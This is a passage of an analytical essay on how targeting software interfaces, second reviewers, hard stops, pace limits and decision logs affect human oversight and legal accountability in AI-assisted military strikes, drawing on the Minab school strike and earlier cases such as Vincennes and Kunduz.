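The experiment gives only general support to recording the operator's judgement first, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Advice about a meal is also much easier to hide than advice about a target, since a building's presence on the list already shows that the machine nominated it. A targeting screen could avoid this by showing an analyst recent images, asking what the building is used for now, and then revealing whether it was nominated. The queue would have to include some buildings that nobody had nominated. This might take a few minutes per target, and some analysts would then stick to a wrong first answer.

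*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) treats it as an open question whether forcing designs work when people rely on AI-written text. An officer who reads a language model's summary of a target file is relying on such text. If the summary omits a new school gate, the officer won't discover it by thinking harder about the summary.

Requiring operators to state a reason for approval is meant to counter strong automation bias, because a person who has to write down why the target is lawful must address the contrary evidence. The best test of such a requirement comes from antibiotic prescribing. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016), software prompted some doctors to justify doubtful prescriptions in a note that would appear in the patient's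 record. Their inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent, but the rate in the comparison group also fell, from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent, so the prompt accounts for only about seven percentage points of the drop.

If the interface asks only for a reason, an officer under pressure can type "as briefed" 200 times. A narrower question, such as "Which evidence from the past year shows military use?", is harder to answer with a stock phrase. Answering it might add a minute or two per target, and officers would no longer be able to approve a whole batch with one reason.

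### Alert fatigue and hard stops

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after seeing too many that don't matter. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. Many of those overrides were sensible, so the rate reflects unhelpful alerts as well as careless clinicians.

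In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied what causes alert fatigue. Clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit, and repeated reminders lowered acceptance further. Yet responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. The study was observational, but it suggests that people tire of uninformative warnings more than of warnings as such.

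Targeting software should make each warning worth reading. In the earlier invented example, 600 of 1,000 targets had an age warning and three of those 600 were no longer military, so one warning in 200 mattered. Suppose the software reserved its strongest warning for old records near homes or schools, and that this left 60 targets, including two of the three mistakes. One strong warning in 30 would then matter. The drawback of having fewer strong warnings is that the third mistake would still get only an ordinary one.

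If a target's record is out of date, a hard stop would keep the approval control inactive until someone added recent evidence of military use. This is the only measure on the display that forces anyone to find information missing from the file, and it could take from 20 minutes to several hours per target.

In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) report a randomised trial of an alert that was close to a hard stop. It blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Doctors gave up the combination after 57 per cent of alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent under usual practice, but the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients.

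That clearly shows that hard stops work and that they also do harm. The harm came when a doctor had a good reason to proceed and the software had no quick way to accept it. A stop on targets needs an exception that a named senior officer can grant for one target at a time. It also needs to guard against users getting around it by saving the old report again under today's date.

### A second reviewer, human or machine

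Adding a second person does little if both people look at the same screen. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, gave a simulated flight task to two-person crews and to people working alone. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had failed to announce and to follow its wrong directions.

Breast screening is the better model. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, combined studies in which two readers examined each X-ray. When the readers' disagreements went to arbitration, screening found more cancers and recalled fewer women for further tests. Computer aids for a single reader had no significant effect on detection and increased recalls. Current aids are much stronger, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's software, but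 the benefit of two separate readings probably carries over.

A targeting screen should hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, who should start from different sources. This doubles the staff time, but not the waiting time if the two work in parallel. Civilian harm specialists are well suited to the second review. According to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, these specialists' reviews had become routine in recent years and covered both the presence of civilians and lower-risk ways to strike. The measure fails if the second reviewer is junior to the first and learns what answer the command wants.

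After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that check targets a second time. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that they re-examine the underlying intelligence to "identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

This sounds like the right kind of tool, because it searches for reasons not to attack. But the claim rests on one unnamed source, who didn't say how many anomalies it found, how often it raised false alarms or how many errors it missed. It is also unclear whether a flag blocks approval or only appears on the screen.

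A machine checker that reads the same database entry and old photograph as the analyst will find them consistent, even if they are wrong. At Minab, the useful facts were in other sources. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the main target database, and that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. A public map is a useful check because military analysts didn't make it. An enemy could add a fake school to one, so a person should investigate any mismatch instead of assuming the map is correct.

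The checker could also make people less careful. Before Maven had these functions, some Central Command staff reportedly already expected it to flag stale data. The Los Angeles Times, citing people familiar with Palantir's contracts, adds that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise. Now that the functions exist, the expectation is more reasonable, and an error the checker misses may get less attention than before. A short line listing the sources it searched, and those it couldn't open, would help users judge how much to rely on the checker when it flags nothing.

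### Planted errors and a limit on pace

Reviewers who see hundreds of sound proposals in a row tend to miss the bad ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

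Airports project fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards whether they caught them. A targeting cell could measure how often its reviewers miss errors by inserting false proposals in the same way, such as one that lists a clinic under an old military label. Suppose 20 reviewers each handle 50 proposals a day, two of them false. The false ones take up 4 per cent of reviewing time. If the team misses 40 of the 200 false proposals in a five-day week, its true miss rate for errors of that type is probably between 14 and 26 per cent.

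Staff may learn to recognise the fakes, and reviewers who expect fakes may reject more real targets. A false proposal with a real clinic's coordinates could also become a real attack if a reviewer approved it and nobody withdrew it, a danger that airports don't face. The software must therefore stop false proposals from reaching a weapon, and the safest ones would use invented locations.

A limit on approvals per hour prevents a growing queue from shortening each review:

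Maximum approvals per hour = reviewers × 60 / minimum minutes per target

With 20 reviewers and a minimum of 12 minutes per proposal, the limit is 100 proposals an hour. The screen would show the remaining allowance, and extra proposals would wait. This protects against haste and fatigue, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers study a file for 12 minutes rather than just leave it open. An average limit also lets staff spend a few seconds on easy targets and save the time for hard ones. That may be sensible, but it could also let a school be approved as a target after only a few seconds of review.

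US rules set a similar limit for technicians who examine cervical smears. They may examine at most 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes per slide. The rule shows that a regulator can set such a limit where missed errors kill people. It does not establish that 100 is the right number, and a military force would have to take measurements to set its own limit.

### Abort controls that work until impact

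All of these measures act before approval, but civilians may enter the target area afterwards. Whoever learns of this needs a direct way to stop the attack. The display should show the time left before impact, the last moment at which an abort will work, and a safe place to divert the weapon, because a diverted missile still has to land somewhere.

The time available to abort a strike after launch varies widely by weapon. A cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes 68 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres, and an operator can redirect some types in flight. An operator cannot redirect or stop an unguided shell once it leaves the barrel. An abort option does not delay approval, but it requires a radio link that the enemy may jam and a person who is still watching.

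People also have to be willing to abort. Airline pilots should break off a landing if the approach is unstable, and they have a simple, well-practised manoeuvre for doing so. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that they did so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Most of the landings they continued ended safely, which helps to explain why they so rarely break off. A military force would need to practise aborts and avoid punishing people for those that turn out to be unnecessary.

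### A building with a ten-year-old record

Suppose a database entry from 2016 lists a building as a naval headquarters, and a staff officer nominates it as a target for the first night of a campaign. If the interface shows targets in a plain list, approval could take a few seconds. The times in the following redesign are invented.

| Step | On the screen | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Age and source | "Last evidence of military use: 2016, one report" | 5 seconds |
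| Hard stop | Approval control inactive until someone adds evidence from the past year | None in itself |
| First analyst | Old and new images side by side, with a question about present use before the nomination appears | 40 minutes |
| Machine check | Conflicts with public maps, other databases and the no-strike list, beside the supporting evidence | 7 minutes |
| Second analyst | Different sources, with the first answer hidden | 40 minutes |
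| Commander | A typed reason that cites the new evidence | 3 minutes |
| Until impact | New conflicts sent to someone who can abort | One person watching |

This takes 90 minutes of work, but the wait is about 50 minutes if the two analysts start together. If the building has become a school, the new image shows a playground, so the analysts record the building as a school and the stop stays in place. If sentries still guard the gate and recent intercepts come from inside, the commander can approve the building as a target within the hour. If cloud hides the site and nobody has other evidence, the building remains unapproved, as the legal presumption in cases of doubt also requires.

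There is normally time to recheck planned targets before a strike. According to Albergotti, reviewers do this in the last 24 to 48 hours and send any targets that look odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. The redesign would run that comparison on every old record, so that it no longer depends on a reviewer noticing something odd.

The number of buildings makes this difficult. Checking 600 would take 20 analysts more than four ten-hour days, and a single commander would need 30 hours for the approvals alone. The command would have to start earlier, appoint more approvers or leave some buildings off the first night's list. With an automatic first pass, analysts could begin with buildings near homes and schools that have old records, but the stop would still block the rest until they were checked.

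### The same steps against an incoming missile

Suppose a radar crew sees an object 60 kilometres away, approaching at one kilometre a second, and must launch an interceptor within 35 seconds. The 50-minute procedure would take more than 80 times as long as the crew has. Even typing the commander's reason would take longer than the missile's flight. A second analyst could not open a separate source in time, and an operator asked to judge the track without the computer would have little information to use. A limit on engagements per hour would make no sense during a missile attack, because the enemy decides how many missiles the crew must intercept.

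A fast system can keep some of the measures in a smaller form. The display can show the age of the last identification reply and whether the object is climbing, both of which the crew can read at a glance. Software can compare the track with airline routes and civilian transponder codes in under a second and show any conflict beside the firing control. The crew may be able to destroy its own interceptor in flight if the object turns out to be an airliner.

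Most of the checking has to happen earlier. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it happens. People have more time to deliberate beforehand but know less about the situation. The researchers think the best design typically lets people make moral decisions as early as possible and leaves last-minute adjustments for real-time control.

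For the battery, prior control means aligning the radar after every move, loading the day's flight routes, testing the transponder queries, and deciding in which sector and for how long the system may fire automatically. Planted airliners should be used only in the crew's exercises, well away from live weapons. These preparations take no time during the engagement, but they can go out of date, as the airline timetable on Vincennes did when the flight left late. Permission to fire automatically should lapse after a set period, or as soon as the missile threat ends, unless someone renews it.

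### When friction costs lives

Officers have good reason to resist added steps, which designers call friction, because a delay can let a missile through or a launcher escape. As the cases of four patients in the warfarin trial show, even a well-meant block can hurt the people it should protect.

People also get round steps they find pointless. Staff may share a senior officer's password, paste in stock reasons or make the real decision over a radio call that leaves no record. This makes the force slower and its decisions less well checked than before. Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to handle wrong advice better when using interfaces they liked and trusted less. But the average preference for the forcing designs was only slightly lower, at 3.62 out of five against 3.78, so dislike need not rule them out.

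This is a strong objection to using one fixed procedure for every engagement, but the amount of checking can vary with the time available. The software could estimate how long the force can wait before the attack loses its value, subtract the time needed to launch, and require the checks that catch the most errors in the time left. With 20 seconds, that might be one more identification query. With ten minutes, it might be the newest image, a search of the no-strike list and a second person watching a different feed. With a day, there would be time for the whole procedure for the old building. This is consistent with the view of Van Diggelen and colleagues that human control is meaningful only when the person has enough time to understand the context and decide.

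Units may get around such a scheme by calling every target urgent. The urgent setting should therefore depend on facts that others can check, such as whether the object is moving, attacking or about to leave, and not on a deadline set by their own headquarters. An enemy headquarters that is directing an attack at that moment may qualify even though the building can't move. The log should record who declared the urgency and why, and a monthly count would show whether the urgent route had become the normal one. If 80 per cent of the fixed buildings a unit targeted received only the 20-second checks, the commander would know that the unit was routinely bypassing the longer procedure.

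## Who answers when a check fails

After a mistaken attack, commanders may discipline the people involved, prosecutors may charge them, the attacking state may owe reparation, victims may receive money, and someone may sue the company that built the equipment. Each of these has its own test, so an attack can be unlawful without anyone having committed a crime, and a government can pay a family without admitting fault.

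The interface matters because lawyers judge attackers by the information they had, or could reasonably have obtained, at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the needless destruction of northern Norway, because he had mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. For an officer who approves targets at a desk, the relevant information is mostly what the screen showed or what the officer could have opened with a click.

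### Discipline and neglect of duty

A military can reprimand, retrain or remove an officer for poor work without proving a crime. According to Prospect's *The weekly constitutional*, which cites Reuters, the Minab inquiry became a "15-6", a formal administrative investigation that can lead to disciplinary sanctions.

Neglect can also be an offence under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, which covers dereliction of duty. Joseph Orenstein, who analysed the Minab strike for Just Security, prefers this charge to an international prosecution. In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), he explains that a prosecutor would have to prove that an officer had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that the officer meant to hit a school.

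Interface design affects how easy that is to prove. If a rule requires staff to re-verify every record older than a year, and an on-screen alert repeats it, an officer can hardly claim not to have known. But the civilian harm review that nobody carried out for Minab was optional, so skipping it was probably not an offence in itself. Making checks advisory therefore saves a force time and shields its officers.

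### When a mistake becomes a war crime

Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that not every violation of the laws of war is a war crime. The attacker's state of mind usually makes the difference. An attacker who means to hit civilians acts with intent. One who knows of a substantial risk of hitting them and goes ahead without justification is reckless. One who misses a risk that a careful person would have noticed is negligent.

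Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) counts serious violations as war crimes if people commit them deliberately or recklessly. Cox's *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) concludes that international tribunals have accepted recklessness only under specific conditions. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court, so a trial there over Minab is unlikely whichever standard applies.

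A failure to verify can be evidence of a war crime, though it is not one in itself. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* makes this point and also argues that the failure at Minab was so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny intending such an attack or accepting the risk. That inference seems too quick. One would also expect a gross error if nobody had looked at a recent image, and someone who never saw the playground did not knowingly accept the danger to the children in it.

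To see how much depends on the display, suppose three officers approve the same school as a target, from the same ten-year-old record:

- The first officer's screen has the line "last evidence of military use: 2013; possible school on site". He dismisses it. This is strong evidence of recklessness.
- The second sees "needs review", the same words that appear on 600 of the day's 1,000 targets. She may be negligent, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that she knew of a substantial risk to this building.
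- The third sees no warning, because the alert stayed behind in an older database. He may have done nothing wrong, and the fault may lie with whoever connected the two systems or approved them for use.

Batch approval complicates the second case. If each of the 600 old records independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of describing a civilian building, an officer who cleared them all with one click would have about a 95 per cent chance of approving at least one such building. She could be almost sure that the list contained an error but have little reason to doubt any particular entry. Criminal trials normally concern a particular attack, so the large, foreseeable risk from approving a whole batch may not fit any single charge well.

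Responsibility also depends on how much time the person had. An operator with ten seconds before a missile arrives may have had no chance to find the contrary evidence, but an officer who had all afternoon needs a better explanation for missing it. If the log records only the moment of approval, investigators cannot tell whether someone studied the file for an hour or opened it and clicked.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and an operator who made a mistaken strike may not have committed one if they saw no alerts on the screen and acted in good faith. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander's own decisions, such as clearing the alerts or setting an impossible pace,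 were criminal.

### State responsibility and compensation

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer was at fault. This makes excuses based on what the display showed much weaker. The officer who approved the Minab target may never have seen the analyst's 2019 note about the site, but both worked for the same government. In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele cites the lawyer Marko Milanovic's argument that since journalists identified the school from open sources, it is hard to believe that the military could not.

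Human Rights Watch says the government responsible for a violation must investigate, prosecute where appropriate, and make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. These duties are hard to enforce. After Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under two aviation treaties and a 1955 treaty of friendship. The aviation treaties do not cover an attack on a school, and the United States ended the friendship treaty in 2019.

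Militaries often make condolence payments without accepting legal liability. Such a payment may be the only one available to a victim's family. It arrives sooner because nobody has to establish what went wrong first, but it leaves no finding for later designers to learn from.

### Claims against suppliers

Relatives of Vincennes victims also sued companies that had helped build Aegis, the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims against the government and the companies. The law that lets people sue the government excludes claims over wartime combat activities, and the judges held that suits against contractors over the same attack would defeat the purpose of that exclusion.

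Contractors have another defence from a 1988 Supreme Court case, *Boyle v. United Technologies*. It protects a supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about but the government didn't. The extent of contractors' immunity is contested, and in 2025 the Court agreed to hear *Hencely v. Fluor*, in which a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber sued a contractor.

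Palantir has said it is not responsible for the data behind the Minab strike. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg, in the investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the government retains primary responsibility for the quality of the information in Maven. If so, the Pentagon would have trouble blaming the company for the old record. But the contracts do not settle whether the display misled its users.

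Former senior military officials who now work for Palantir keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters. If any of them knew that staff there expected Maven to flag stale data and did not correct that belief, their silence could matter under the warning part of the *Boyle* test. There is no public evidence that they knew. Investigators could check training slides, help requests and the wording on the screen, which would be better evidence than either side's recollection.

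### What happened after earlier attacks

| Case | People involved | Victims and their governments |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No punishment | $61.8 million for the families of 248 Iranians, in a 1996 settlement |
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others | $4.5 million for the dead and injured; $28 million for the building |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Administrative action against 16 people; no criminal charges | About $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury; $5.7 million to rebuild |
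| Kabul, 2021 | No punishment | An offer of condolence payments and help to leave Afghanistan |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An Iranian court jailed the missile unit's commander and nine others | Iran offered $150,000 per victim; four countries sued it |

After the Vincennes shootdown, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected even a proposed letter of censure for one air-defence officer. The captain, Will Rogers, later received the Legion of Merit for his period in command. His superiors had judged his decision reasonable given the information he received, which left little basis for discipline. In the Gettysburg case, the decision was judged unreasonable, which gave the Navy a basis for holding people to account.

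*“Mistakes” in War* (2024) recounts that General John Campbell told the Senate the Kunduz attack was a mistake. The military's investigators found violations of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, but General Joseph Votel, who announced the outcome in April 2016, said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. On that view, the investigators did not need to decide whether anyone had been reckless. *“Mistakes” in War* addresses this problem with proposed reforms that include legal responsibility for recklessness and changes to the wider system.

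The military disciplined 16 people over Kunduz, including a general, with penalties ranging from counselling and retraining to removal from command. After Kabul, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted two senior commanders' recommendation that no one be punished. In that case, many people had misread the same video, and none had obviously broken a rule.

The payments vary for reasons that have little to do with how badly anyone behaved. The Iranian families in the Vincennes airliner case received an average of about $250,000 for each person killed, roughly 40 times the payment for a death in Kunduz. The payments were made in different decades and countries, but the Iranian families' government also had a case before an international court.

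These cases offer limited support for the fear that militaries make a scapegoat of the person at the console. Nobody was punished in the two best-known American cases, Vincennes and Kabul. The Iranian case fits the fear better, since the commander of the unit that fired received the heaviest sentence, but families of the victims dismissed the trial as a way of protecting more senior people.

### The withheld report on Minab

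Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation in March 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. But his command carried out the attack, and its choices about pace, software and staffing also have to be judged, so there is a good case for an outside body to review the findings.

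Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon said in October that the investigation was still under way. By then, according to The Straits Times, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told some staff that the report would not come out before the November midterm elections. News coverage since the start of November mentions no release, so the report was apparently still unpublished in early December 2026.

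Members of Congress have tried several ways to get the Pentagon's report. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed it over (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to him in October. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The Senate's draft also has language meant to compel the report's release, along with that of other civilian-harm investigations. By early December, there was no sign of an agreed final bill.

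The House rule's 30 days begin only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon decides when that is. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike, with an interim report if the investigation was unfinished, would be harder to avoid. The report also goes to a committee and need not be published. A public version could leave out sources and weapons data and still include the age of the record, the wording of the alerts and the number of people who reviewed the target.

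Hudson wants Congress to go further. Under his "civilian stop rule", credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the software in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. The ICRC has similarly recommended that militaries retest or suspend AI systems when there are concerns about their reliability or legality. A suspension could do harm if the software also performs useful checks, because staff would go back to slower manual methods during a war. Suspending only the function in doubt, such as bulk approval of old records, would reduce that harm.

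### The UN finding and the American response

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran published its conclusions on 17 September 2026. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, both at Minab and in a strike on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd the same day. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires, and the report is not legally binding.

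The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. *UN Report* (2026), an Antiwar.com article by Kyle Anzalone, describes this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building, which a quick reader could take to mean that the attackers knew it was a school. The preliminary US investigation also indicates that the missile hit the building its planners had chosen, so there is little dispute that the building was the intended target, but there is dispute over what the planners knew about it.

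On that point, the mission based its judgment on recklessness. According to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*, the mission judged that the failure to update the databases and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence" because the United States knew of a substantial risk that the target was civilian. The mission also cited public statements by Trump and Hegseth as evidence that they had given less priority to protecting civilians and obeying the laws of war.

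The case is weakest where it moves from the state to an individual. A government can have a warning in one database and an old record in another, and its defence secretary can give a dismissive speech, without any one person knowing enough to be reckless about this school. The speeches are evidence of an attitude, but not of what anyone saw on a screen. CNN's account of commanders who set aside alerts about old data would be much closer to the evidence a prosecutor needs, if the alerts covered this building and the commanders saw them.

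According to Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*, the attackers were grossly negligent if they failed to identify the school, and reckless if they knew it was there and took no precautions. The mission's theory covers a case between these, in which an officer doesn't know that a building is a school but does know that the file is too old to rule it out.

Other lawyers have doubts about the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris published *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) two days after the report. Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information, so the mission had to work without the logs.

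The American response did not address these points. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the council. If the Pentagon's records show that nobody saw a usable warning, publishing them would be a better defence.

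### Measuring a person's share of a decision

An inquiry may want to know how much the person who approved a target really decided. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, test a way to estimate this. It uses the entropy measure they had applied to weapons, which gives the part of a decision that the machine's output does not predict:

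Human share = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

X is the person's action, Y is the machine's classification, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together.

Suppose software examines 1,000 objects and labels 500 as targets. The officer approves 490 of those, rejects the other ten, and approves none of the 500 objects not labelled as targets. H(X) is almost 1, H(Y) is 1 and H(X, Y) is about 1.07, so the officer's share is about 7 per cent.

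Douer and Meyer ran two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with help from better or worse systems. They compared the share of responsibility a perfectly rational person would have with the share calculated from each participant's choices and with participants' own ratings of their contribution. The predicted share correlated strongly with both, except when participants were poor at the task and had a much better system. Those participants relied on the system too little and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

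The measure describes causal influence, which is different from blame. In the example, the officer's share would be 7 per cent whether the ten targets he rejected were all schools or were picked at random. The share is also an average over many decisions, while an inquiry usually concerns one. An officer who always follows the machine has a share of zero, but that would be a perverse defence if he had an hour and a recent photograph for each target.

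It would be more useful to compare the officer's measured share with the theoretical share, which is what an ideal officer would contribute with the same screen and the same time. If the screen shows only the machine's verdict, even an ideal officer cannot contribute anything, and the designer or commander is responsible for a measured share of zero. If an ideal officer would have contributed 20 per cent, a measured share of zero suggests that this officer was not checking. An investigator could estimate the theoretical share by giving the same files to careful reviewers, although they would need the original time limit and must not know which target turned out to be a school.

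The formula also leaves out whoever chose the software, the threshold and the number of reviewers. More than one person can bear full legal responsibility for the same failure, such as an officer who ignored a clear warning and the commander who ordered him to ignore it.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system he barely controls, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A human approver is in this position if he has 20 seconds to decide, can't open the sources and has a superior waiting for the list. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that AI decision-support software can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions, and that speed, bias and system errors can distort accountability.

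The opposing view is that there is no gap in responsibility, because somebody chose the tools and the tempo. Commanders must assess how reliable their intelligence is, and Gbele extends this duty to the AI systems that process it. She criticises the "human error" label for Minab because it draws attention away from the earlier stages that shaped the final decision. Lawfare likewise published an argument that mistakes in target selection do not excuse anyone from responsibility, and that the Minab investigation should consider Hegseth's dismantling of the civilian harm staff.

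Holding the commander answerable seems right in principle, because a commander who sets a daily quota can work out how little time it leaves for each target. Fault is harder to prove, since the commander may not know the software's error rate, may have had assurances from the people who bought it, or may have received the deadline from a political superior. A reason for the urgency, written down at the time, would make fault easier to judge.

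These grounds do not excuse every approver, because some have the evidence, time and authority to refuse. They would have less reason to use them if they knew that the commander would take all the blame. A fairer rule would hold approvers responsible for the checks they could have made with the screen and time they had, and commanders responsible for any checks they made impossible.

### The records an inquiry needs

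Investigators can apply that rule only if the system kept the right records. The Vincennes investigators could not recover what the captain and his two senior officers did at their consoles, so the most important users left the poorest trail. For each target, a system should preserve:

- **Screen contents.** This means what the particular user saw, including the order of the evidence and anything hidden because of the user's clearance. Rebuilding the page later from the current database is not enough, because someone may have corrected the record after the strike.
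- **Data age and source.** The log needs separate dates for the latest image, the latest evidence of military use and the last clerical edit.
- **Warnings.** The exact words, where they appeared, who saw them, and how many other targets carried the same one that day.
- **Dismissals.** Who cleared the warning, on whose authority, and whether one action cleared a whole batch.
- **Review time.** The time the file was open and the time the user was active in it, since a file can stay open through lunch.
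- **Reasons.** What the approver wrote before the attack. An explanation from after the attack is weaker evidence, because by then the writer knows the result.

The same log should include the command's own decisions, such as the software version, the threshold, the staffing, the daily quota and any deadline from above. Without them, an investigator will be able to see that an officer was rushed but not who was responsible.

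Storage is a weak excuse for not keeping a log of saved screens. If each screen takes two megabytes and each target needs ten screens, 1,000 targets a day produce 20 gigabytes. Secrecy is a more serious concern, because the log would be very valuable to an enemy. An inspector general could hold a sealed copy outside the command, which would also make the log harder to alter.

Officers whose decisions are logged may protect themselves, for example by rejecting anything doubtful. The US military already partly addresses this problem in aviation, where safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality and a separate legal investigation handles discipline. Targeting inquiries could be split the same way. Both investigations would have access to the logs, but the confidential interviews could not be used in disciplinary cases.
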